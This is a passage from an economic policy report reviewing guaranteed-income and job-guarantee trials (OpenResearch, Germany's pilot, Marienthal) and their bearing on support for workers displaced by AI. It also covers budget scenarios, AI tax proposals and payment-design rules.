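### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The non-profit OpenResearch ran the most thorough of the new American trials, with some funding from Sam Altman. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; figures revised January 2026) reports the effects on work. From November 2020, 1,000 randomly chosen people received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The results therefore measure the effect of an extra $950 a month. The small payment also gave the control group a reason to stay in touch, and 96% of all participants answered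 the final main survey.

Participants were aged 21 to 40, with household incomes of no more than three times the poverty line. About two thirds were women, 57% had children at home and a third lived with a partner. Household income averaged $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

People who received $1,000 a month were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group, with a plausible range of about 1 to 7 points. They worked 1.3 fewer hours a week. Excluding the payments, their own yearly income was about $1,800 lower. Their households' income was about $3,200 lower, or 28 cents for each extra dollar paid. The household figure is partly a judgement. Participants' answers implied a fall of $4,300, but the researchers scaled it down because people tend to be inaccurate when they estimate a whole household's income as a single total.

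The 4.1-point figure combines surveys, which showed a 2.3-point fall in employment, with employers' reports to state agencies, which showed a 6.6-point fall. In Seattle and Denver, employer records had shown smaller falls than interviews did for several groups, because families could raise their payments by hiding wages. OpenResearch's participants had no such motive because their payments did not depend on their earnings. Employer records miss some freelance and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

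Several patterns from the 1970s reappeared. Most of the lost hours came from people who were not working at all. In the surveys, 74% of the control group had a job and the group averaged 30.3 hours a week, or 41 hours per worker. If the additional people without jobs among those receiving payments would have worked 41 hours each, they account for about 0.9 of the 1.3 hours lost. The effect also grew during the trial and seemed to shrink towards the end. By the time the payments had stopped, it was no longer distinguishable from chance.

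Recipients also spent an average of 0.8 months longer between jobs than the control group, whose average was 7.8 months. They were more likely to have applied for a job recently, but they sent fewer applications. The longer search did not lead to better jobs. Recipients who worked earned an average of 13 cents an hour less than workers in the control group, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Moffitt likewise found no rise in earnings in the 1970s experiments.

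The clearest contrast with the 1970s results is that women and men responded about equally. Partners also worked less, by about 1.2 hours a week averaged over all participants. Only a third of participants had a partner living with them at the start, so if that share stayed the same, partners worked about three and a half hours less a week on average. Vivalt and colleagues had not planned to test partners' hours, and the drop is no longer statistically significant after they correct for the number of outcomes they tested. But it suggests that couples treated the money as shared, and that a study of recipients alone would miss part of the response.

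### What recipients did with the time, and how they fared

Participants used a phone app to record how they spent whole days. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure and some of it on extra travel. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but there was no clear rise in the number who started one. People in their twenties seemed to cut their work most and may have studied more, though that rise could be due to chance.

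The health results were disappointing. Mental health and life satisfaction improved in the first year but returned to the control group's levels in the second. The researchers found not even a small improvement in physical health, in either surveys or biological measurements. The share of recipients reporting a disability was 4.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 31%, though this difference had faded by the final survey. More visits to doctors could have led to more diagnoses, or people out of work may have become more willing to describe themselves as disabled. A long follow-up would be worthwhile because Price and Song found more applications for disability benefits decades after the Seattle-Denver payments.

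*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received the money spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely. These parents also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, though they may have noticed more problems because they were watching more closely. The children did not do noticeably better at school. This does not support the hopeful results from North Carolina and Gary, although the pandemic disrupted schooling during part of the trial.

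### Germany's trial

In Germany's basic income pilot project (*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*), a charity called Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from June 2021. More than two million people had applied. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the recipients with 1,580 people who got no monthly payment. To get a reliable comparison from so few recipients, the researchers sorted eligible applicants into groups of 32 with similar incomes, jobs, health and political views, and chose recipients at random within each group.

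Employment was only 0.3 percentage points lower among recipients than in the comparison group. Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, the same reduction as in the American trial, but with so few recipients this could be due to chance. About 3% seem to have moved to part-time work, and a similar share started training or education, which could also be due to chance.

The German and American results are compatible, although people often contrast them. The margin of error for German employment is about 5 points either way, so a fall of 4.1 points, as in Texas and Illinois, would be within it. The German trial rules out a mass withdrawal from work, but it cannot show that Germans respond less than Americans.

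The recipients were also very different people.

| | OpenResearch | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 21–40 | 21–40 |
| Household | 3 people on average, 57% with children | One person, no dependent children |
| In paid work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Women | About 67% | 48% |
| Income limit | Household income up to three times the poverty line | Personal income of €1,100–2,600 a month after tax |
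| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 |

Bernhard and colleagues also report that the charity excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits, who would have lost some or all of those benefits. The charity had invited equal numbers of supporters and opponents of basic income to the first survey, which makes the sample less one-sided than one drawn only from supporters. But nearly everyone in the trial already had a job, so it mainly tests whether employed people quit and provides much less evidence about whether unemployed people stop looking for work.

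The German recipients fared better in other ways. They saved about a third of the money, according to Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*. Their mental health and life satisfaction improved markedly, and much of the gain outlasted the payments. Maximilian Kasy, one of the trial's researchers, and Lukas Lehner discuss the contrast with North America in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), and argue that payments have to be generous and predictable before people can change their lives.

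Predictability cannot explain why the German results differ from OpenResearch's, since both trials paid a fixed sum for three years. Generosity might, because the German payment went to one person while the American one usually had to support a family. The control groups also differed. Members of the German control group knew they had missed out on €1,200 a month, and disappointment may have lowered their answers. OpenResearch's control group did not know it was a control group, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Cash Rules Everything Around Me* (2025).

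### More than a hundred American pilots

In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. The pilots paid about $481 million to nearly 41,000 people. Only 52 had published results for individuals. Of these, 35 had assigned the payments at random, and 30 of those 35 reported employment outcomes.

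On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points in the 30 trials. But the results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, and most of that spread probably comes from small samples. Half the trials paid 151 people or fewer. With 151 recipients and 175 controls, about half of them in work, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. In the trials that gave enough information, an average of 37% of participants also dropped out. Dropout at that rate widens the margin to about 14 points, so a trial of this size could not reliably detect a real fall of 4 points.

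Dropouts can also bias the result. Suppose that 50 of 100 recipients and 50 of 100 controls have jobs, and that every recipient answers the last survey but 20 of the working controls are too busy to. The researchers will find 50% of recipients and 37.5% of controls in work, and report a gain of 12.5 points when there was none. If the controls who drop out are mostly out of work, the trial will instead understate the effect of the cash on employment. The Denver trial, which had the largest gain, lost nearly half its participants.

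The simple average gives a trial with 100 recipients as much influence as one with 3,202. Weighting each trial by its number of recipients changes the average from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 0.4 points. The four trials with at least 500 recipients averaged a fall of 3.2 points.

| Trial | Payment | Recipients | Change in share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | $1,000 a month for 12 months | 3,202 | −4 points |
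| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $200–400 a month for 9 months | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| Texas and Illinois (OpenResearch) | $1,000 a month for 36 months | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | About $500 a month for 24 months | 695 | −5 points |

The 3.2-point fall is more believable than the 0.8-point rise, but it is also uncertain. The Los Angeles trial lost 55% of its original sample, and Chelsea's payments were small and brief. In Compton, University of Chicago Urban Labs report no clear effect on participation overall, but a 13-point fall in employment among people who had worked part-time and no fall among full-time workers. The estimate therefore depends heavily on OpenResearch. The other 26 trials averaged a rise of 1.4 points, but their results vary so much that the margin of error on this average is about 3.5 points, so a modest fall is also possible.

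Corinth and Mayhew also advise caution, because all the trials took place during or soon after the pandemic, when Congress was sending cheques to most households or prices were rising fast.

### The more favourable reading

Jack Landry of the Jain Family Institute chose four trials for their rigour and concluded that, taken together, they were consistent with "no appreciable work disincentive." The trials were OpenResearch, Compton, Chelsea and Baby's First Years, which paid new mothers $333 a month. The institute supports guaranteed income, and its researchers evaluated the Compton trial. By Corinth and Mayhew's figures, employment in the four trials fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The two sides have similar numbers but disagree about whether a fall of two or three points matters, much as people in the 1970s disagreed about whether a 13% fall in hours mattered.

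Landry accepts that the trials did little for health, education or new businesses. He thinks advocates should stop promising that cash will transform lives or pay for itself. In his view, the case for cash is that it reduces hardship and steadies the incomes of people in insecure jobs. The better trials seem to support that claim.

The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, goes much further in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) and says that cash strengthens employment. The memo draws on more than 40 pilots, including one in Seattle where employment rose from 37% to 66%. That figure has no comparison group. People often join such programmes when they are short of work, and some would have found jobs anyway. In Ithaca, New York, the memo reports a 10-point rise in full-time work among recipients, while Corinth and Mayhew find no effect when they compare recipients with controls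 and count any job, full-time or not.

The Economic Security Project also says that people who work less tend to drop second jobs and spend the time with their children. This may be true of some single parents, but in OpenResearch's trial as a whole, the fall in work came mostly from people leaving their main job, and time spent on childcare did not rise.

Kasy and Lehner instead ask what the lost work costs other people. Recipients who choose to work less prefer the time, so the fall in their earnings is not in itself a harm to them, but the government loses tax. In Germany the loss was about €90 a month for each recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, though this estimate too could be due to chance. Vivalt and colleagues put the American loss at about 4 cents for each dollar paid. The lost tax gives a usable standard for how large a fall in earnings is too large, at least for people who do not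 value work for its own sake.

### What a flat payment leaves out

Because all these payments were flat, the trials measured only the income effect. The 1970s plans also reduced payments as earnings rose, which gave people a second reason to work less. Even if people had not changed in fifty years, the new trials should show a smaller fall in work than an equally generous negative income tax would.

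The table puts the results in the same units, with weekly hours multiplied by 52. The 1970s figures are the range across Denver, Manitoba and New Jersey in Riddell and Riddell's re-analysis.

| | Payment | Hours worked per year | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands, 1970s | Shrinks with earnings | −43 to −173 (−2% to −10%) | −1 to −5 points |
| Wives, 1970s | Shrinks with earnings | −86 to −144 (−21% to −36%) | −5 to −7 points |
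| OpenResearch | Flat | −67 (−4%) | −4.1 points |
| Germany | Flat | −70 (−4%) | −0.3 points |

The falls in hours in the recent trials are at the low end of the 1970s range, as expected from the difference in design. But the margins of error are wide, running from a fall of 131 hours to a fall of 3 for OpenResearch, and from a fall of 174 to a rise of 33 for the German trial.

Moffitt's summary of the 1970s results allows a closer comparison because he estimated the effect of raising the guarantee without changing the take-back rate, which is close to adding a flat payment. Prices have risen about fivefold since 1977, so OpenResearch's extra $950 a month was worth roughly $44 a week in 1977 dollars, a little over twice the $20 increase in Moffitt's estimates. His figures would therefore predict that husbands work about 0.9 fewer hours, wives 1.8 fewer and single mothers 4 fewer.

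The actual fall of 1.3 hours lies between the predictions for husbands and wives. Unless everyone else in the trial barely responded, the prediction for single mothers looks too high, which fits Riddell and Riddell's finding that the original studies overstated how much single mothers cut their work. The calculation is rough, but it gives no reason to think people now respond to extra money very differently. When Vivalt and colleagues asked economists to forecast their results, one group from the National Bureau of Economic Research predicted the fall in work fairly accurately.

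The new trials cannot show how people would respond today to losing part of their payment as they earn. A plan for displaced workers that takes back 50% of earnings would probably reduce work by more than OpenResearch's flat payment did, and each dollar of lost wages would raise the payment by 50 cents. If household earnings fell by 28 cents for each dollar paid, as they did in Texas and Illinois, the government would pay another 14 cents and also lose tax revenue. Charities and existing public budgets paid for the pilots, so none tested the effect of the taxes needed to fund a flat national payment.

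The trials also provide little evidence about married couples, who were the main subjects of the 1970s experiments. Across the American pilots that reported marital status, an average of only 15% of participants were married, and the German recipients all lived alone when they joined. Corinth and Mayhew found somewhat larger falls in employment in pilots with more married people. OpenResearch and the German trial also admitted nobody over 40, so neither shows how a 55-year-old who has lost a long-held job would use the money.

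## What changes when jobs are scarce

The experiments tested whether people would turn down available work. If AI displaces workers on a large scale, many of them will have no job offers. A government would then have to decide how much to pay people whose work employers no longer want, and whom to tax for it.

The 1970s results offer little direct help, because Seattle and Gary, the two sites with mass layoffs, also give the least reliable estimates.

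### AI and employment by late 2026

Mass displacement has not happened in the United States so far. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year. Someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, so the rate can stay low while fewer people work.

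*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on AI and jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and finds no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the firms in these records grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI.

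Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This leaves their employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

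Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap narrows when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Even so, SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead and found no significant rise among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or other groups. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made no difference. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who fails to find a programming job and works in a hotel lowers employment in exposed occupations but does not raise unemployment.

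Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a third estimate, that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. The researchers who made the estimate caution that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

If AI mainly reduces hiring, unemployment insurance will miss many of the people affected, because it replaces part of the wage from a job someone has lost. A graduate who was never hired usually can't claim it. A guaranteed income could cover her, but if the plan counts household income, she might get nothing while she lives with parents who earn too much to qualify.

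### A payment designed for the poor

A payment near the poverty line was a large sum for most families in the experiments, but AI may displace people who earn much more. Suppose two households lose all their earnings under the plan used in earlier examples, which has a $16,000 guarantee and a 50% take-back rate.

| | Earned $20,000 | Earned $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income before, including any payment | $26,000 | $60,000 |
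| Income after | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Share of income kept | 62% | 27% |

American unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. If the cap didn't apply, the household that earned $60,000 would get $15,000 in six months, nearly as much as the guarantee would pay it in a year.

Unlike most families in the experiments, a household whose income has fallen from $60,000 to $16,000 is much poorer than before and has a strong reason to look for work. It could therefore respond quite differently to cash support, but this is an inference, since none of the experiments enrolled many such households.

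Not everyone at risk is well paid. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites an estimate by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre that workers more exposed to AI tend to be better placed to change jobs. Still, millions of exposed workers, many of them in clerical and administrative work, would struggle to do so.

### What displacement does to the budget

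In a hypothetical group of 100 households, 90 earn $60,000 and 10 earn $20,000. Only the households earning $20,000 are below the $32,000 break-even income, and each receives $6,000. The plan costs $60,000, or 1.1% of the group's total earnings of $5.6 million. The table shows how the cost changes if people choose to work less, and if they lose their jobs.

| | Cost of payments | Share of total earnings |
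|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $60,000 | 1.1% |
| The 10 low earners cut their earnings by 13% | $73,000 | 1.3% |
| The 10 low earners stop work altogether | $160,000 | 3.0% |
| 6 better-paid households lose all earnings | $156,000 | 3.0% |
| 20 better-paid households lose all earnings | $380,000 | 8.6% |

Losing six good jobs costs about as much as having every low earner stop work. If 20 are lost, the cost is more than six times the original, although nobody has become less willing to work. The cost rises even faster as a share of total earnings, because those earnings have fallen to $4.4 million.

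If the government funded the plan by taxing earnings above $32,000, the tax rate would have to rise from 2.4% to 19.4%. Each household still earning $60,000 would pay about $5,400 a year instead of $670.

A larger guarantee would protect displaced workers better but make the tax problem worse. To replace half of a $60,000 income, the guarantee would have to be $30,000. With 20 households displaced, the plan would cost $800,000, or 18% of earnings. The break-even income would rise to $60,000, which is exactly what the 70 households still in good jobs earn. None of them would have earnings above that level to tax, and any that worked a little less would qualify for a payment.

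The $1.2 million that the 20 households used to earn may still be in the economy. If machines do the same work, some of that money pays for the machines, and the rest goes to the firms' owners as profit or to their customers as lower prices. If the owners received all of it, a 27% tax on this extra income would cover the $320,000 of new payments. Where the money goes therefore affects the budget much more than a fall in working hours of the size the experiments found.

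### Three kinds of labour market

How much it matters that recipients work less depends on what happens to the jobs they leave. The table shows what happens when a worker who earns $20,000 stops working because of the guarantee. Stopping raises the worker's payment from $6,000 to $16,000. The table is based on simple economic reasoning because no experiment has tested these cases.

| | Who does the work | Number of people in work | Change in total payments |
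|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs are rationed | Someone who was unemployed | Unchanged | None |
| Machines are available at a fixed cost | A machine | One fewer | +$10,000 |
| Work is plentiful | Nobody, until higher pay attracts someone | Up to one fewer | Up to +$10,000 |

Jobs are rationed when more people want them at the going wage than employers will hire. If 100 people want 90 jobs and one worker leaves, an unemployed person takes the job. That person's payment falls from $16,000 to $6,000, which cancels the increase in the payment to the worker who left. An experiment in a town with rationed jobs would still record a fall in work among people offered the payments, because most of the jobs they gave up would go to people outside the study. The offer effect would be accurate but a poor guide to total employment.

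Dynan and colleagues likewise think policymakers may not worry much about people working less if jobs are permanently scarce. They suggest governments might even encourage earlier retirement and shorter working weeks, though this helps only if displaced workers can do the jobs that others give up (an unemployed bookkeeper, for example, cannot take over from a retiring electrician).

If employers can always buy a machine to do a job for, say, $15 an hour, they won't pay a person more than that. When people withdraw from work, employers buy machines and wages stay the same, so no rise in pay draws people back. This is the extreme case of the earlier wage formula.

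The falling cost of machines is the greater danger in this market. A person who works 2,000 hours a year at $15 an hour earns $30,000 and receives $1,000 from the plan. If the machine's cost falls to $8 an hour, the wage must fall to $8 too. The person then earns $16,000 and receives $8,000, so the government pays eight times as much to someone working the same hours. The incentive to work also weakens, because a year's work now adds $8,000 to the person's income instead of $15,000. If the legal minimum wage is above $8, the job disappears.

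When new work is plentiful, payments that lengthen the gaps between jobs leave useful work undone and cost taxpayers money. This was the concern in the 1970s, and the experiments are most relevant in this case. But the available work may not suit the people who have been displaced. Dynan and colleagues write that a decade after mechanical switches replaced American telephone operators, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

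Unlike wage insurance, a guaranteed income pays such workers less if they take a new job. Until 2022, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages, for up to two years. Without a cap, that formula would pay $10,000 a year to someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one. The guaranteed income plan would pay this person $16,000 for staying out of work and nothing after taking the job. Research on the trade programme found that wage insurance substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run.

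All three markets could exist at once. With unemployment at 4.0%, most of the American economy still looks like the market with plentiful work. For young people in exposed occupations, hiring has fallen but base pay has not, which looks more like job rationing than cheap machines pulling wages down. This reading is tentative because the data are descriptive.

### Growth would not pay for it automatically

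Dynan and colleagues tested whether the government could afford generous support without new taxes if AI makes the economy much richer. They used four scenarios for the next 30 years, which they present as illustrations, not forecasts. Without the extra growth, federal debt was expected to rise from 101% of national output (GDP) in 2026 to 175%. The last column shows how much lower debt would be in each scenario.

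| What AI does | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer people in work | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all incomes | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points lower |
| Raises top incomes | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| Displaces workers while new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | About 49 points lower |
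| Displaces workers permanently | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt still rises from today's level in every case. Most of the improvement comes from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy, including pensions that keep up with prices but not with wages. Congress has tended to raise many kinds of spending as the country grew richer, so the improvement may not last. A new cash programme would also offset some of it.

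The permanent displacement scenario has twice as much extra growth as the others but reduces debt no more than two of them do, because all the new income goes to capital. The researchers estimate that the federal tax rate on capital income is about 15%, compared with an average of about 26% on the income of the top fifth of households. At the higher rate, the ratio of debt to GDP would be 94 percentage points lower, which would put it below its current level.

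These scenarios are much milder than the budget example in which 20 households in 100 lose everything. In today's labour force, a 6% loss of workers would be about 10 million people. Paying each of them $16,000 would cost at most $160 billion a year, and less if some had working spouses. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

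### Taxing capital and AI companies

Congress could tax capital more by raising rates on profits and investment income, or by taxing wealth. It could also tax consumption above a moderate level, which would reach owners of capital when they spend their gains. Higher taxes on capital would discourage some investment, and companies can move money abroad to avoid them. But if most of the gains from AI go to capital, even a modest increase would raise a lot of money.

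Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. It would tax large AI companies on either the tokens they sell (the units of text that models process) or their AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would start at 2% and 3% and rise once unemployment passed 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

At the starting rate of 3%, AI companies would need more than $5 trillion in yearly revenue to fund the $160 billion of payments, so the tax rate would have to rise steeply. Tying the rate to unemployment might not raise it enough. In the permanent displacement scenario, unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, while the share of people in the labour force falls by 4. Most of the people without work would therefore not count as unemployed or push up the tax rate.

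The bill's sponsors also want the tax to save jobs. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026) argues that it would offset the tax advantage companies get when they automate a job. In the example of a machine that costs $15 an hour, a 3% tax passed on in full would raise the cost to $15.45, so a worker could charge up to that much before the employer switched to the machine. The tax would protect few jobs if the machine's cost were falling quickly.

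Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. Dynan and colleagues note that public ownership is harder to reverse than a tax rate and harder for companies to avoid. Public ownership would also expose the public to losses, and politicians might interfere in how the companies are run. A special levy on AI firms has another problem: "AI firm" is hard to define when nearly every business uses AI.

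Few of these plans would pay a guaranteed income. Casar's tax would fund public jobs. According to supporters' statements published by Senator Mark Kelly's office in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), his bill would tax technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. CBS News reports in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* that Senator Ron Wyden would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumped. Sanders's shares come closest to a payment for everyone.

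### The case for guaranteed jobs

Under a job guarantee, the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it and cannot find it elsewhere. Supporters argue that cash does not replace the daily routine, colleagues and sense of being useful that people lose along with their wages. In an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, work improved wellbeing more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill the day, so the result may not apply to a laid-off accountant.

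Many Americans seem to share the supporters' view. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 people on how to provide incomes if machines did almost all paid work. Of those surveyed, 39% chose a guaranteed jobs programme and 31% chose a universal monthly payment. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, also puts full employment ahead of cash. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

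The best evidence from a rich country comes from a job guarantee in Marienthal, Austria, where researchers in the 1930s documented the despair that followed the closure of the town's only large factory. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of the surrounding municipality who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Participants trained for about eight weeks and then took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or, more often, worked on local projects at a social enterprise. Joining was voluntary, but nobody who was offered a job turned it down.

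Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one member of each pair to start the program four months earlier. In February 2021, the early group had monthly incomes €392 higher than those still waiting, who averaged €888. They also reported greater wellbeing and felt more active and more respected. Symptoms of depression and anxiety did not clearly change. Only about 40 people answered the questions on wellbeing, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

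A job guarantee could also displace ordinary jobs, for example if the town stopped hiring gardeners because participants did the gardening. Kasy and Lehner compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns and found that long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, with no visible rise in short-term unemployment. They calculate that they would have detected a rise if every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one. They could easily have missed a smaller effect, because even the fall in total unemployment was no larger than the random differences between towns.

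The estimated cost of the programme has changed since the 2025 draft, which reported that participants' extra income fully matched the cost. The version accepted for publication, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the cost at €237 a month per participant and the gain in income at €102. Each euro spent raised incomes by 43 cents, so the case for the programme depends on the value of the work and of participants' greater wellbeing. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, in a brief by the same two researchers, recommends guaranteed jobs mainly for the long-term unemployed, alongside a basic income for everyone.

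A larger programme offered up to two years of fully subsidised work to long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) uses the age limit to estimate the programme's effect. Two years after the programme ended, participation had raised regular, unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points, mostly through jobs at new firms and in new industries. This is encouraging for older displaced workers, whom the recent cash trials left out. But jobs were available when the participants looked for them, which might not be true after mass displacement.

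A national job guarantee would also cost far more than a basic cash payment. Representative Ayanna Pressley has proposed one that would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Employing 10 million people at that wage for 2,000 hours a year would cost $500 billion in wages alone, about three times as much as paying each of them $16,000. The public would get the workers' labour in return, but someone would have to organise and supervise it.

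The United States has created public jobs on a large scale before. In the 1930s, two federal programmes each employed about 3 million people, in a labour force of around 50 million. Much of that work was construction, which now needs more skill and machinery. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would be more suitable, because some of it needs little training and many families cannot afford it. They expect machines to take on a growing share of care too, but think people will still want much of it from other people.

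## Which design lessons carry over and which do not

The designers of the 1970s experiments wrote their payment rules for low-paid families whose earnings rose and fell but rarely stopped for good. Someone who loses a well-paid job to automation may have savings and a mortgage, need money within weeks, and never find similar work again. Some of the old rules would suit this person, but others would delay help for months.

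### Counting income by the month or by the year

A worker might earn $5,000 a month from January to June, then lose the job and earn nothing for the rest of the year. Under the plan from earlier examples, with a $16,000 annual guarantee and a 50% take-back rate, the monthly guarantee is $1,333 and payments stop when monthly earnings reach $2,667.

If the government counts income by the year, the worker has earned $30,000 and is due $1,000. An agency that relies on tax returns would pay it the following spring. If the government counts income by the month, the worker gets nothing for the first six months and $1,333 a month for the other six, or $8,000 in all.

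Monthly counting meets the need but treats people with the same yearly income differently. A neighbour who earns $2,500 every month also makes $30,000 a year, yet receives only $83 a month. In *Accounting Alternatives for a Negative Income Tax*, Klein and Asimow (1970) explain how the rules they wrote for the rural experiment dealt with this problem. When a family earned more than the break-even amount, the rules carried the excess forward for up to a year and counted it as income in later months when the family earned less.

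In a simplified version of this rule, the worker has $14,000 in excess earnings by the end of June and uses up $2,667 of that each month without work. The excess lasts through November, with a little left for December.

| How income is counted | Payment for each month, July–November | Payment for December | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the year | none | none | $1,000, paid the next spring |
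| By the month | $1,333 | $1,333 | $8,000 |
| By the month, with excess earnings carried forward | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The carry-forward rule is fair to a fisherman who earns a year's income every summer and knows it must last through the winter. But Klein and Asimow recognized that a steady worker who expected the job to last would probably not have saved the excess. They hoped that unemployment insurance would help most such people and that emergency welfare would help the rest. If the worker in the example had also earned $5,000 a month throughout the previous year, the rule would block all payments for nine months, while unemployment insurance usually runs out after six.

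A programme for displaced workers should therefore count income by the month and carry earnings forward only for people whose work stops and starts every year. Some people who quickly find another good job would receive more support than a steady worker with the same yearly income, but the government could recover part of the difference through their taxes once they are earning again. The programme should not pay by the month and settle accounts with everyone at the end of the year, because the worker in the example would owe $7,000 while still unemployed.

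Basing payments on average income over the past twelve months is another way to avoid overpayments, but payments then adjust slowly. A family whose income fell from the break-even level to zero would get a twelfth of the guarantee in the first month and the full amount only after a year. Klein and Asimow noted as an advantage that people who found work would keep most of their pay for a while, because their payments would also shrink slowly. A programme could respond at once when income falls and gradually when it rises, though it would cost more than one that responded quickly to both.

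### Reports, savings and take-up

According to GAO, monthly income reporting worked well enough in the experiments that some states adopted the reporting and payment methods for ordinary welfare and reported savings. A national programme would be harder to run. Widerquist points out in *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* that researchers watch families closely, so a trial does not show how hard it is for an agency to track changing incomes and for people to prove they qualify. Mass layoffs would add to the difficulty by producing many new claims at once. Payroll data from employers could replace most of the forms, but not for freelance work. The rural experiment let self-employed people report once a year, so January's income might not affect payments until 15 months later.

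The experiments' rules on savings would suit displaced workers better than those of ordinary welfare. Welfare refused people with more than a small amount of savings, which penalised those who had been careful with money. The rural experiment counted a tenth of a family's savings and other property as income each year, after exempting homes and some other assets up to a limit. A displaced worker with $50,000 above the exemption would be treated as having $5,000 more income and lose $2,500 of the payment, but would not have to spend the savings before getting help.

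Complicated rules are of little use if families cannot follow them, and more than half of the participants questioned in the rural experiment could not say roughly what their guarantee was. Klein and Asimow rejected the method they thought fairest for using up carried-forward earnings because it was complicated and hard to explain. Someone deciding whether to take a low-paid job mainly needs to know how much better off the job would make them. The agency could print that figure on every payment notice.

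Take-up was high when researchers approached families directly. In the retrospective by Levine and colleagues, Watts recalls that almost nobody in New Jersey refused to take part. In Dauphin, Mincome staff knocked on every door, but residents then had to mail in an application. *More Normal than Welfare* (Calnitsky, 2016) reports that no more than a fifth of residents ever received a payment, although Forget had estimated that about a third of families qualified at any one time. The two figures measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that many eligible people did not claim. Displaced workers who have never dealt with a benefits office might be even less likely to apply, so enrolling people automatically when their wages stop would be safer.

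### When two programmes reduce payments for the same earnings

Families in the experiments had to choose between the guaranteed income and welfare, so extra earnings never reduced both payments at once. President Nixon's plan would have added a negative income tax to the existing programmes. Moffitt recounts that Friedman objected to this in 1969, telling Congress that a family on several programmes could lose nearly all of any extra earnings.

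Suppose an unemployed worker receives the $16,000 guarantee and a $10,000 housing subsidy that falls by 30% of income. The worker is offered a job that pays $20,000. If both programmes look only at wages, the rates add up:

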